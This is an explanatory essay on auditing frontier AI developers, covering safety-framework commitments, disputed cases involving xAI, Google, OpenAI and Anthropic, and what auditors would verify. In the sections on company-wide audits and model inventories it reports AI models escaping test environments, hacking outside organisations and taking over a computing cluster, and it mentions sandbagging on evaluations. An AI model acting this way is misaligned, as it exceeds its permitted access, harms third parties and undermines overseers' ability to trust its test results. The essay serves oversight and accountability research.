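# Auditing AI developers: what rigorous audits require and why competition discourages them

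## What an audit of an AI developer is

In an audit of an AI developer, a qualified outside party systematically examines both what the company says about the safety and security of its systems and how it actually runs them. The auditor judges evidence, much of it confidential, against stated criteria. The developers in question build the most capable AI systems and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The idea borrows heavily from financial auditing, in which an outside accountant inspects a company's private books and tells investors whether its published accounts are accurate.

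Audits are needed because the evidence for a developer's claims is inside the company. Suppose a developer announces that it tested a new model for dangerous abilities, added safeguards, and followed the steps its own rules require before releasing it. The test logs, the safeguard settings and the emails approving the release are on the company's servers. A customer can try the product but can't tell from doing so whether someone left a bad test result out of the published summary. Kahn (2026) writes in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that consumers, businesses and governments "simply have to trust what the AI labs say about these tests". Miles Brundage, the former policy chief in the title, spent seven years at OpenAI and told Kahn that the companies "kind of write their own rules".

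### Three parties, four ingredients

The developer makes claims and opens its records, and the auditor examines them. The third party is whoever relies on the result, such as a hospital deciding whether to use a model, an insurer pricing a policy, an investor, a regulator, or a member of the public who bears some of the risk without having bought anything. An examination whose result stays inside the company may still improve safety, but it gives none of these parties a reason to trust the company.

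An audit needs a claim, a criterion, evidence and a conclusion. For example, a developer might claim that before release it tested a model for the ability to help build a biological weapon, and that its filters block such help. The criterion is the rule the auditor holds the developer to, which may be a law, an industry standard or the developer's own safety framework (its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them). The evidence might include raw test logs, the filter settings in the live product and interviews with the people who ran the tests. In the conclusion, the auditor states whether the claim is true, whether the developer met the criterion, and how confident readers can be in the finding (one proposal uses four levels of confidence).

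The criterion is easy to neglect. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, the fullest proposal so far, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that checking a company's claims achieves nothing if the claims are as trivial as "we thought about safety before deploying this system". They also find that safety frameworks often set a very high threshold for unacceptable risk and that claims about safeguards are often vague. So they want auditors to judge a company against the law and the industry's best practice as well as its own promises.

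The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that six companies signed in September 2026, has the same weakness. It includes outside audits, and according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. A system could pass that test and still be dangerous if its designers never thought about the danger.

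### What an audit is not

In everyday use, "audit" can refer to several related activities that Brundage and colleagues distinguish. *Evaluation* is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it. *Verification* is checking whether a particular claim or commitment is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training. Their "frontier AI auditing" requires both. An outside party uses "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify the developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

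Either half can be done alone, but that leaves a gap. An evaluation may show that a model can write working malware without settling whether the company broke any rule by releasing it. An auditor can also confirm that a training figure is accurate without learning whether the model is safe.

*Internal audit* is the same kind of checking done by the company's own staff. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out an end-to-end framework for it. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the White House accord asks for internal and external checks as distinct layers. Under the accord, each company should run controls on its models, have an internal team check that the controls operate, have an independent outsider assess whether they work, and have a board committee receive all the reports.

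An internal audit team will often find more than outside auditors would, because staff know the systems better. But the team answers to managers whose schedule a bad finding would upset. Brundage and colleagues cite aviation as a warning. By the time of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, the American regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests in that process, and in internal surveys 39% of them reported "undue pressure" from management.

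*Public disclosure* means publishing information and leaving readers to judge it. It helps auditors by giving them specific claims to check. It cannot replace them, partly because readers cannot test what they read and some facts should stay private. For example, developers already withhold details of how they think someone might misuse a model to make a chemical or biological weapon. An auditor who has read the full document can at least tell the public whether the deletions were reasonable.

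*Government inspection* is harder to distinguish from auditing, since an inspector may do exactly what an auditor does. The main difference is that an inspector has the authority of the state, while a private auditor may have only a contract. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They argue that agencies struggle to hire specialists at industry salaries and to keep up with the technology, and that giving the whole job to the state would concentrate power over AI in one institution.

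Their own figures are in tension with the argument about government capacity. At the start of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR, one of the best-known non-profit evaluators, had between 21 and 50 employees. Tests by the British institute and its American counterpart also found problems that developers fixed before release. But the American body has far fewer resources, so Britain may be the exception. The concern about concentrated power does not depend on staffing.

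### Four cases

The definitions are easier to grasp when applied to things people already do.

A *capability test through a public interface* is an evaluation in which a researcher sends a model questions and scores the answers. It may verify a published score, but the researcher sees only what any customer sees and learns nothing about how the company made its decisions.

In a *penetration test*, a company hires experts to attack its own network as a real intruder would. The experts get privileged access and often find weaknesses that in-house teams missed. On its own, the test only evaluates the company's defences, and usually only the client sees the results. It becomes part of an audit when an auditor uses the results to check a stated security claim. An easy break-in proves that the defences are weak, but if the testers fail, a hostile state might still succeed.

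A *watchdog's scorecard built from public documents* is closer to an audit than it first appears, because it covers the whole company, applies explicit criteria and publishes a grade. But it is an assessment, not an audit, because the watchdog has no evidence from inside the company and can grade its promises without learning whether it keeps them.

The last case is an *outside review of a company's risk report using confidential material*. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models. It examined the company's methods and evidence and read an unredacted version of a relevant document. This review counts as an audit because METR used inside evidence to assess a claim and published its conclusion. Brundage and colleagues place it among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels, but they also write that frontier AI auditing as they define it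 "does not yet exist". Both statements can be true if the review was an audit of one report and not of the developer that wrote it.

### Which companies, and why the whole company

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI systems at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Brundage and colleagues include any company whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, whether it trained them from scratch or substantially extended an existing model. A company that only builds a product on someone else's model is not a frontier developer.

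They define the frontier by capability rather than computing power because capability is more directly related to the risks. Computing power can also be a misleading proxy. Early rules counted the computing power used in a model's initial training, but later training stages and the computation a model uses while answering then became more important. Their definition can still miss specialised systems that have dangerous abilities but score poorly on general benchmarks.

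Much of the urgency comes from the prospect of *transformative AI*, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The argument for audits does not strictly depend on that prospect. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage observes that even familiar technologies like electricity and the internet gave rise to industries devoted to managing their risks. A belief in transformative AI ought to change how much certainty one demands from an audit, and how soon.

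The main reason to audit the company, even though the model is what might do harm, is that an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the danger. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways of making it.

The simplest way for an audit to go wrong is to examine the wrong system. A developer has many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners, and variants with fewer restrictions for particular customers. Some are never released to the public. *Internal deployment*, the use of a system inside the company that built it, can involve more capable models or broader permissions than the product on sale, and a clean report on the flagship product does not cover them.

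Even if auditors examine the right system, it can change afterward. Engineers can connect it to a new tool, loosen a filter or route some users' requests elsewhere without changing the underlying model, and any of these can alter what the system does.

Safe parts do not always add up to a safe whole. A model may refuse a harmful request in one conversation but provide the same help in harmless-looking pieces spread over several accounts. Conversely, strong controls may keep the overall risk low even when the model itself is worrying. An auditor who examines only the model will misjudge the risk in both cases.

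The last error concerns security. A company may guard its public product well but protect its research systems poorly. A thief who copies the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are in effect the model) can run it without any of the product's safeguards.

Mascellino describes four incidents in 2026, reported by Anthropic, in which Claude models reached the internet from environments meant for evaluation and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. The harm arose during testing, so an auditor who examined only the finished product would have had no reason to look at how the company isolates its tests.

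A company-wide audit therefore examines computing hardware and governance as well as the models. Records of hardware use can reveal a large training run that the company did not disclose. Governance covers who may approve a release, what happens after an incident, and whether staff feel free to object. Such an audit is slower and depends more on judgement than running a benchmark, and Brundage and colleagues concede that it is hard to achieve. In January 2026 they knew of no explicit outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture.

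### Where the idea came from

Early writing on AI audits focused on the algorithm. *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (2021) considered law enforcement, health care and banking, and defined algorithm auditing as the science and practice of "evaluating, mitigating, and ensuring algorithms' safety, legality, and ethicality". That definition barely covers the developer. Meanwhile, academics and interest groups were carrying out such audits case by case.

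Later proposals were broader. Some modelled AI audits on financial audits, and others combined checks on a company's governance with checks on its models and their applications. Brundage traces his proposal to an earlier paper with many coauthors, which proposed outside auditing to make AI development more trustworthy. The paper tied auditing to the problem of an AI arms race, because competitors have less to fear from following standards if they can trust one another to follow them too. In January 2026 he launched AVERI alongside *Frontier AI Auditing*. AVERI is a think tank that promotes audits of frontier developers but doesn't sell them.

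The idea soon entered politics. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies to confirm that a promised slowdown was real. Krywko noted in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet existed for what a rigorous audit involves. Three American states had meanwhile laid legal groundwork for audits, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

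The White House accord followed later in September, and in early December its six signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The accord's wording is "auditor or evaluator", which blurs the distinction the proposal depends on. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it also doesn't specify who qualifies or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise with work of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the text does have this gap.

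## When a developer acts against its commitments

A commitment is a company's public statement that it will or won't do something in circumstances that other people can recognise when they arise. Many commitments in safety frameworks are conditional. For example, a developer might commit not to release a model that can help a novice build a biological weapon unless certain safeguards are in place. A goal is weaker. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, added a roadmap of goals that the company described as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" (Anthropic, 2026). If Anthropic misses one of these goals, critics can fairly complain, but it hasn't broken a commitment.

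A company can depart from a commitment in at least five ways, and an audit is much more useful against some than others.

In an *open breach*, the company publicly does what it said it wouldn't do. Suppose its framework bars the release of any model above a certain test score, and the company publishes a higher score for a new model on launch day. Outsiders can spot the breach by comparing the two numbers. An auditor might rule on whether the limit applied to that model, but would add little else.

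A *concealed breach* leaves no public trace. For example, a company might skip a required test or run it badly, then publish a summary that gives no hint of the problem. Unless an employee or the company discloses the breach, outsiders can discover it only by reading internal records, so audits are most useful for this kind of breach.

Anyone can detect a *missed deadline* for publishing a document by checking the date. If the company set itself a deadline to run tests every three months, someone has to check the logs to see whether it did.

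A company can also rewrite a commitment to remove a requirement before the condition that triggers it arises. An auditor who applies the current text will then correctly report full compliance. The auditor could still establish when the company decided on the change and which test results it had at the time.

Finally, a company can word a commitment so vaguely that nothing could breach it. A developer that says it "may consider" a pause "as appropriate" has kept its word whatever it does. More access to the company's records won't help the auditor, who needs a better criterion than the company's own text.

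### Scoring the industry

Several groups have tried to measure how well AI companies keep their promises, but most have measured something slightly different because the evidence they would need is private.

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust, and nine more had signed by July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the original text. A company got a point for each indicator that its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

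A zero on this scale means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. It doesn't prove a breach, because the companies had not promised to publish proof, except under one commitment on public reporting. The lowest scores are the hardest to interpret. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of them may have poor security, while others may have good security but sensibly avoid publishing details that could help thieves. A few hardly develop models in the first place. Readers can't tell from public documents which explanation applies to which company. Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the design of the pledge, since nobody created a way to monitor whether companies carried it out.

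The promises companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 are easier to check, because one of them was to publish a safety framework. Sixteen companies signed and four joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which leaves eight that had not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six companies that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

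Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI mainly examined what the twelve published frameworks commit developers to. They graded each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries like aviation and nuclear power, and marked down evasive phrasing. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%.

These scores overstate how badly the companies are doing. The paper calls its benchmark aspirational, and a young industry was bound to do badly against practices that others took decades to develop. A fairer comparison is with the 54% that a company would score if it copied the best provision any of the twelve had already adopted on each criterion, which is still three times the median score.

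The scores are based only on the text of the frameworks, so they are poor evidence of which companies keep their promises. A careless company with well-drafted documents might outscore a careful one with terse documents. The scores are much better evidence of how hard it would be to show that a company had broken a promise. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, and many thresholds rely on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Meta was firmer about stopping development, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model no more dangerous than one already available might not count.

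The most recent broad assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public material and a company survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In the institute's summary, the best grade for safety frameworks was a B-.

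The Future of Life Institute's overall grades cover research, governance, harm to users and much else, so they don't measure promise-keeping. But the Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if they approach a danger line. All four were among the eight companies that METR had listed in December 2025 as having conditions for halting development. The finding doesn't separate companies that weakened their pledges from those that voided them, so telling which did what requires looking at each company.

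### What companies promise about audits

METR found some provision for accountability in all twelve frameworks, but the provisions themselves are less encouraging. Stelling and colleagues scored promises of outside and internal audit separately. The table lists the eight companies for which they describe at least some movement towards outside review.

| Company | Outside audit | Internal audit | What the framework offers |
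|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 90% | 25% | Annual outside audits of compliance with the framework |
| Anthropic | 75% | 25% | Outside compliance reviews about once a year, limited to procedure |
| OpenAI | 50% | 0% | Outside checks of security controls and stress tests of safeguards |
| Cohere | 25% | 0% | Outside penetration tests and attempts to provoke bad behaviour |
| Microsoft | 10% | 50% | Internal audit under general corporate rules, no firm outside audit |
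| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | Possible use of outside expertise |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | Possible use of outside expertise |
| xAI | 10% | 10% | Possible outside review, with the reviewers' access specified |

The top score needs a caveat because, as the authors disclose, SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates. The authors also scored only whether a promise exists, not whether it is any good, so a company could score well and then hire an auditor with no relevant expertise.

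Anthropic's reviewers were to check "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so they could confirm that the company had written a required risk assessment without judging whether its conclusion was right. OpenAI, by contrast, promised outside tests of substance for at least some safeguards, but no outside check on whether it follows its framework as a whole. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference, and all of them scored zero on that criterion.

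The Anthropic scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced. The new version keeps the annual procedural review, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. They write that it also adds outside review of the company's risk reports, but requires this only if a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has heavily redacted the report. In April 2026 Anthropic allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, to request an outside review, and required the Trust to approve the choice of reviewers, according to the company's public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, has separate sections on selecting reviewers, their access and what their reviews should contain.

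### xAI and the honesty threshold

The case closest to an open breach involves xAI. Gallagher describes it in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written on behalf of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks such policies and is a party to one of the disputes below. In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework that consisted largely of placeholders. It published a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline. Gallagher reports no explanation from xAI for the delay.

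The August version contained an unusually clear rule that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. About a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI answered that the threshold did not apply because it had built the model for coding. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, also concluded from the company's documents that xAI had violated the policy. Gallagher adds that a dishonest model is arguably more worrying as a coding agent, because it acts as well as talks. There may be sound reasons to exempt some models from an honesty test, but such an exemption belongs in the framework, where people can read it before the release.

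xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. That is within the limit. It is also the kind of result for which an auditor would ask to see every run of the test and not just the published one.

xAI changed commitments in the same framework before they became binding. Stelling and colleagues compared the February draft with the August text. The draft included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The August version omitted these thresholds. xAI also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and instead of saying it would notify law enforcement "immediately", it said it "may" do so. Editing a draft broke no binding rule, but xAI gave no clear justification for the changes.

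### Google and the missing week

In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google commits to new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The updated "Deep Think" mode it released for Gemini 3 on 12 February 2026 appears to bring a material increase. According to Gallagher, the mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

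When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations covered it. Asked again, Google said it had done additional safety evaluations that confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model and that Google spent that week referring people to evaluations of the older one.

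This may have been a concealed breach, but the charge is fairly weak because it depends on an inference about which model was running. And if Google did carry out the additional evaluations before launch, it may have kept its promise to test, even though its answers were unhelpful. An auditor could resolve most of this with records showing which model was behind Deep Think on 12 February and when the tests were done.

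### OpenAI and California's SB 53

The allegation that OpenAI breached its own safety framework remains unresolved. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under that framework. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project. The watchdog said this classification should have triggered safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving its users or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them in place. SB 53, a Californian law in force since January, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a breach of the framework could break the law and lead to fines.

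OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, had already given the company's answer. It said OpenAI had "recently realized" that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. OpenAI said it had meant to require these safeguards only if high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it had no evidence the model was that autonomous. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts had confirmed this and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

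If Calvin is right about the wording, OpenAI has little defense, because it says that its monitoring of internal use happens after the fact and would not be an adequate safeguard against the risks of internal deployment. If OpenAI is right, the dispute depends on whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company admits that it has no robust test for this and has had to rely on substitutes.

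An auditor could look for evidence of how OpenAI interpreted the unclear wording before it had a model to release. The company's account would be believable if staff had applied the narrower reading for months, but it would look like an excuse if that reading first appeared in emails from the week of the launch. California's attorney general might ask the same question, though the office would neither confirm nor deny to Nolan that it was investigating.

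Even a clear law can fail to cover a serious incident. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This triggered no disclosure rule, so an auditor would have had no breach to find. OpenAI has since asked California to extend its AI law, SB 53, to models still in training.

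### Anthropic's changing policy

Anthropic's changes to its commitments are the best documented, largely because the company documents them itself. It issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and reported several lapses. According to Anthropic, it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy required. It judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. Outsiders could hardly have discovered these lapses, so Anthropic deserves credit for reporting them, but it was also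 the only judge of how much they mattered.

Later changes came close to when a rule would take effect. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its next security standard, ASL-3, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, and called the revision minor. That same month, it put ASL-3 safeguards into effect for the first time.

Something similar happened on a larger scale in February 2026. Under Anthropic's old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make a full case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, which replaced the threshold with a higher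 one and dropped the obligation to make the case. However, Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which the old policy did not yet require.

Version 3.0 also removed the industry's best-known promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. That implied Anthropic would pause if the measures weren't ready, which the new version no longer implies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts the promise among many commitments the company abandoned.

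Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends partly on how its policy was worded. Williams and Freund point out that the older versions had an escape clause in a footnote. In the 2023 version, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency". From the second version on, Anthropic could relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. The pause was therefore always conditional on paper, but many people took it to be binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, recalled employees explicitly calling the policy a commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

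Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher argues that this document is vaguer and much less detailed than the company's voluntary policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers, so Anthropic's detailed promises remain voluntary. Stelling and colleagues also judged the voluntary policy more comprehensive. An auditor who checked Anthropic only against the compliance framework would probably find that it had complied.

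### Honest revision and retreat

There is a good argument for letting developers revise their rules, because a developer that never could would have to follow bad rules or write ones too vague to constrain it. Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, when language models were essentially chatbots, and it had to guess which tests would reveal danger. Some of its guesses were wrong. It expected models to cross its thresholds at identifiable moments, but the test results were less clear. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low, while slower laboratory trials gave ambiguous results and were out of date by the time they finished. Some of the safeguards it had planned for later models may also be impossible for any one company to build.

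A strict rule can also bias the judgement about whether it applies. Karnofsky, whom Gallagher quotes, said that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe that Anthropic gave in to it. But a company under that pressure could avoid a pause by interpreting its test results generously, which would be much harder to detect than an announced change to its policy.

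Williams and Freund initially disliked version 3.0 but later accepted it. In their view, Anthropic could keep its promise to pause and follow through, keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop the promise and explain why. Anthropic believed that pausing would leave it unable to do useful safety research while competitors carried on. Williams and Freund think dropping the promise openly was the most honest course. But they also think a public pause would have been a far stronger warning than a report admitting that the risk is too high, and they worry that other companies may copy the weaker commitment without the new reporting that came with it.

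This defence is sound when a company revises a rule because it has learned something, but a company that merely finds a rule inconvenient can use it too, and its announcement will read much the same. Telling the two cases apart requires a record of what changed and why, with the old and new texts side by side. Anthropic does better than most at this. It published its reasons for version 3.0 at length, and its log offers marked-up comparisons for several smaller updates, though not for the 3.0 rewrite, where readers most needed one.

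The record should also show whether each change strengthened or weakened the company's commitments. A company that is learning will sometimes find that its rules were too loose. Anthropic added a threshold for weapons development in March 2025 and strengthened outside review in April 2026, so not all of its revisions have weakened its commitments. Most of the changes that Stelling and colleagues list for xAI between February and August 2025 did weaken its commitments.

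The most telling evidence of why a company loosened a commitment is private: the results it had for its next model when it began drafting the change, and what the old rule would have required for that model. The company's stated reasons deserve some trust if the old rule would have required nothing, because the company then gained little by changing it. If the old rule would have delayed a launch, the company should have to say so. An auditor could test the next model against the old rule each time a developer loosens a commitment.

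## What an audit would have to verify

A full audit would have to verify eight claims, about the company's models, chips, tests, safeguards, security, release decisions, incidents and any pause it has promised. Many of these claims depend on one another. An auditor can test a developer's next model against an old rule only if someone has told the auditor that the model exists. A clean test result means little if the company released a different version from the one it tested, and a good filter offers little protection if someone has already stolen the weights.

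### Which models exist

The company would give the auditor an inventory of its models, including unreleased ones. The auditor would compare it with training logs, the storage that holds model weights and the list of models that staff can use, and would ask researchers what they work with day to day. The inventory can be wrong even if no one lies, because a research team may give an old model better tools and permission to run code without thinking to list the result as a new system.

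Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of judging a company by its most visible system. Suppose auditors spend three months on a public chatbot and find that it reliably refuses dangerous requests, while the company's engineers use a stronger model that has not been trained to refuse them and can edit the company's code. The auditors' report on the chatbot would be accurate, but it would badly mislead anyone who read it as a report on the company. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were unreleased. IFP, an American think tank, writes in a 2026 report on automated AI research that these models also took over one of OpenAI's own computing clusters.

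An inventory of models may be incomplete even if it matches every other document, because whoever left a model off the list may have left it out of the other documents too. But the training of a large model is much harder to leave out, because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months.

### How the company used its chips

*Compute accounting* means tracking what a company's chips did, both to check the work it has declared and to put an upper limit on how much it could have done without declaring it. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), the auditor works out how much computation the chips could have done, subtracts the declared work it has verified, and checks whether the remainder is big enough for a forbidden training run.

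Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so in practice they manage only a fraction of that speed, say 40%. This fraction is their utilisation. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so in that time the chips perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

If the company's records explain 95% of the chip time, the other 5% could hide about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would have taken about 32% of the chip time. The auditor could therefore conclude that no secret training run on these chips crossed California's threshold in those ninety days.

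That conclusion depends on the 40%, which is an estimate. If the chips ran at 45%, they performed 3.9 × 10²⁵ more operations than calculated, two and a half times as many as the 5% gap could hide. If 5% also goes unexplained every quarter, the running total passes 10²⁶ in the seventh quarter, so an auditor who checks each quarter separately could miss a run spread over many quarters.

Declared work is hard to measure too. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, which engineers call recomputation. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a company declares a run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵. At the same ratio, the company above would have used 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the 2 × 10²⁶ it declared as training. An auditor who can't tell whether the chips recomputed anything is unsure about 10²⁶ operations, which is equal to California's threshold.

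A run that stays below the threshold could still be harmful. Another 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations of training might give a dangerous new ability to a model already near the frontier. The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and the hidden run would exceed that amount.

Finally, the sum covers only the chips the auditor knows about, so the auditor would also need purchase records, electricity bills and contracts with cloud providers. In 2025 Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of compute accounting as medium and thought it could be ready in under a year. Brundage and colleagues call it technically challenging and expect auditors to accept companies' figures without checking them, except in the more demanding audits.

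### Whether the tests happened as described

A developer typically claims that it tested a model for a particular ability, by a stated method, and got a certain score. The evidence for this claim is the raw record of the test, including the exact version of the model, the tools and time the model was given, and every attempt it made. The auditor would then rerun a sample of the tests and check whether the scores match.

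The published claim could be false because the company ran the test five times and reported the most reassuring result, or because it tested an earlier, weaker version of the model. The test questions might have been in the model's training data. The model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Brundage and colleagues suggest several precautions. Auditors can write down the questions, the scoring and the pass mark before anyone sees a result. They can put distinctive strings of text in the test material to check later whether a model was trained on it. They should also test a version without safeguards to learn what the model could do if the safeguards failed.

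Rerunning a developer's test can confirm the scores, but not that the test was any good. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had run some evaluations without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. An auditor who repeated them in the same way would have got the same low scores and confirmed them, so auditors need the freedom to design new tests. If a model completes a dangerous task, it has the ability, but if it fails, a better tester might still have got it to succeed.

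### Whether the live product has the tested safeguards

The auditor compares the system that was tested with the one customers use today. The evidence is the live configuration and a log of every change. The configuration consists of the filters, the standing instructions to the model, the tools it can use, and the rules that decide which model answers which request. To check that the model itself is the same, auditors can compare statistical patterns in its answers with those in the answers of the version they tested. Brundage and colleagues warn that the limits of this technique are poorly understood, and that few researchers have studied whether it would detect a changed filter or instruction.

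Changes after the audit are a constant problem, which Brundage and colleagues call "configuration drift". For example, a filter might block any request it rates as at least 20% likely to concern biological weapons. If biology students complain after the audit that it blocks their homework, an engineer might raise the threshold to 60%. The model would have the same name and weights, but the audit report would describe the old filter. A company might also send requests to a cheaper model at busy times of day, so auditors who test at night would miss the system most customers use.

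A product can also be unsafe even when the auditor has checked each of its parts and found nothing wrong. For example, an assistant that reads a customer's private files is fairly safe if it can't send anything out, and so is an email tool that has no access to private data. Once an engineer connects them, the assistant can misunderstand a single instruction and email the files to a stranger. Separate tests of the assistant and the email tool would miss this risk, so the auditor has to test the assembled product under conditions like those of real use.

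### Whether the weights are secure

A developer that claims its model weights are secure has to specify which attackers they are secure against. Weights that are safe from a lone criminal may not be safe from a foreign intelligence service or an employee with a grudge, and Anthropic narrowed its own standard in 2025 to exclude some insiders. To check the claim, an auditor would need a list of every place that holds a copy of the weights, a list of the people and programs that can access each copy, the access logs, and the results of attempts by hired experts to break in.

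The claim fails if there is a copy of the weights that nobody listed, or if a former contractor's account still works. It also fails if the company guards its public service well but leaves the same weights on a research server from which hundreds of staff can copy them. An auditor who tests only the public service will miss this. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers, and think there are probably many more cases that the public doesn't know about. A company that has never discovered a theft may have good security, or it may have failed to detect one.

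### Whether the company followed its release rules and reported its incidents

The auditor wants to know who approved a release, what test results they had, and whether they approved it before the launch. Checklists, decision logs and records of objections help to answer these questions, and interviews with staff show whether people used the checklist or filled it in afterwards. The auditor also has to check when staff wrote the approvals, because those written a week after the launch look the same as those written before it.

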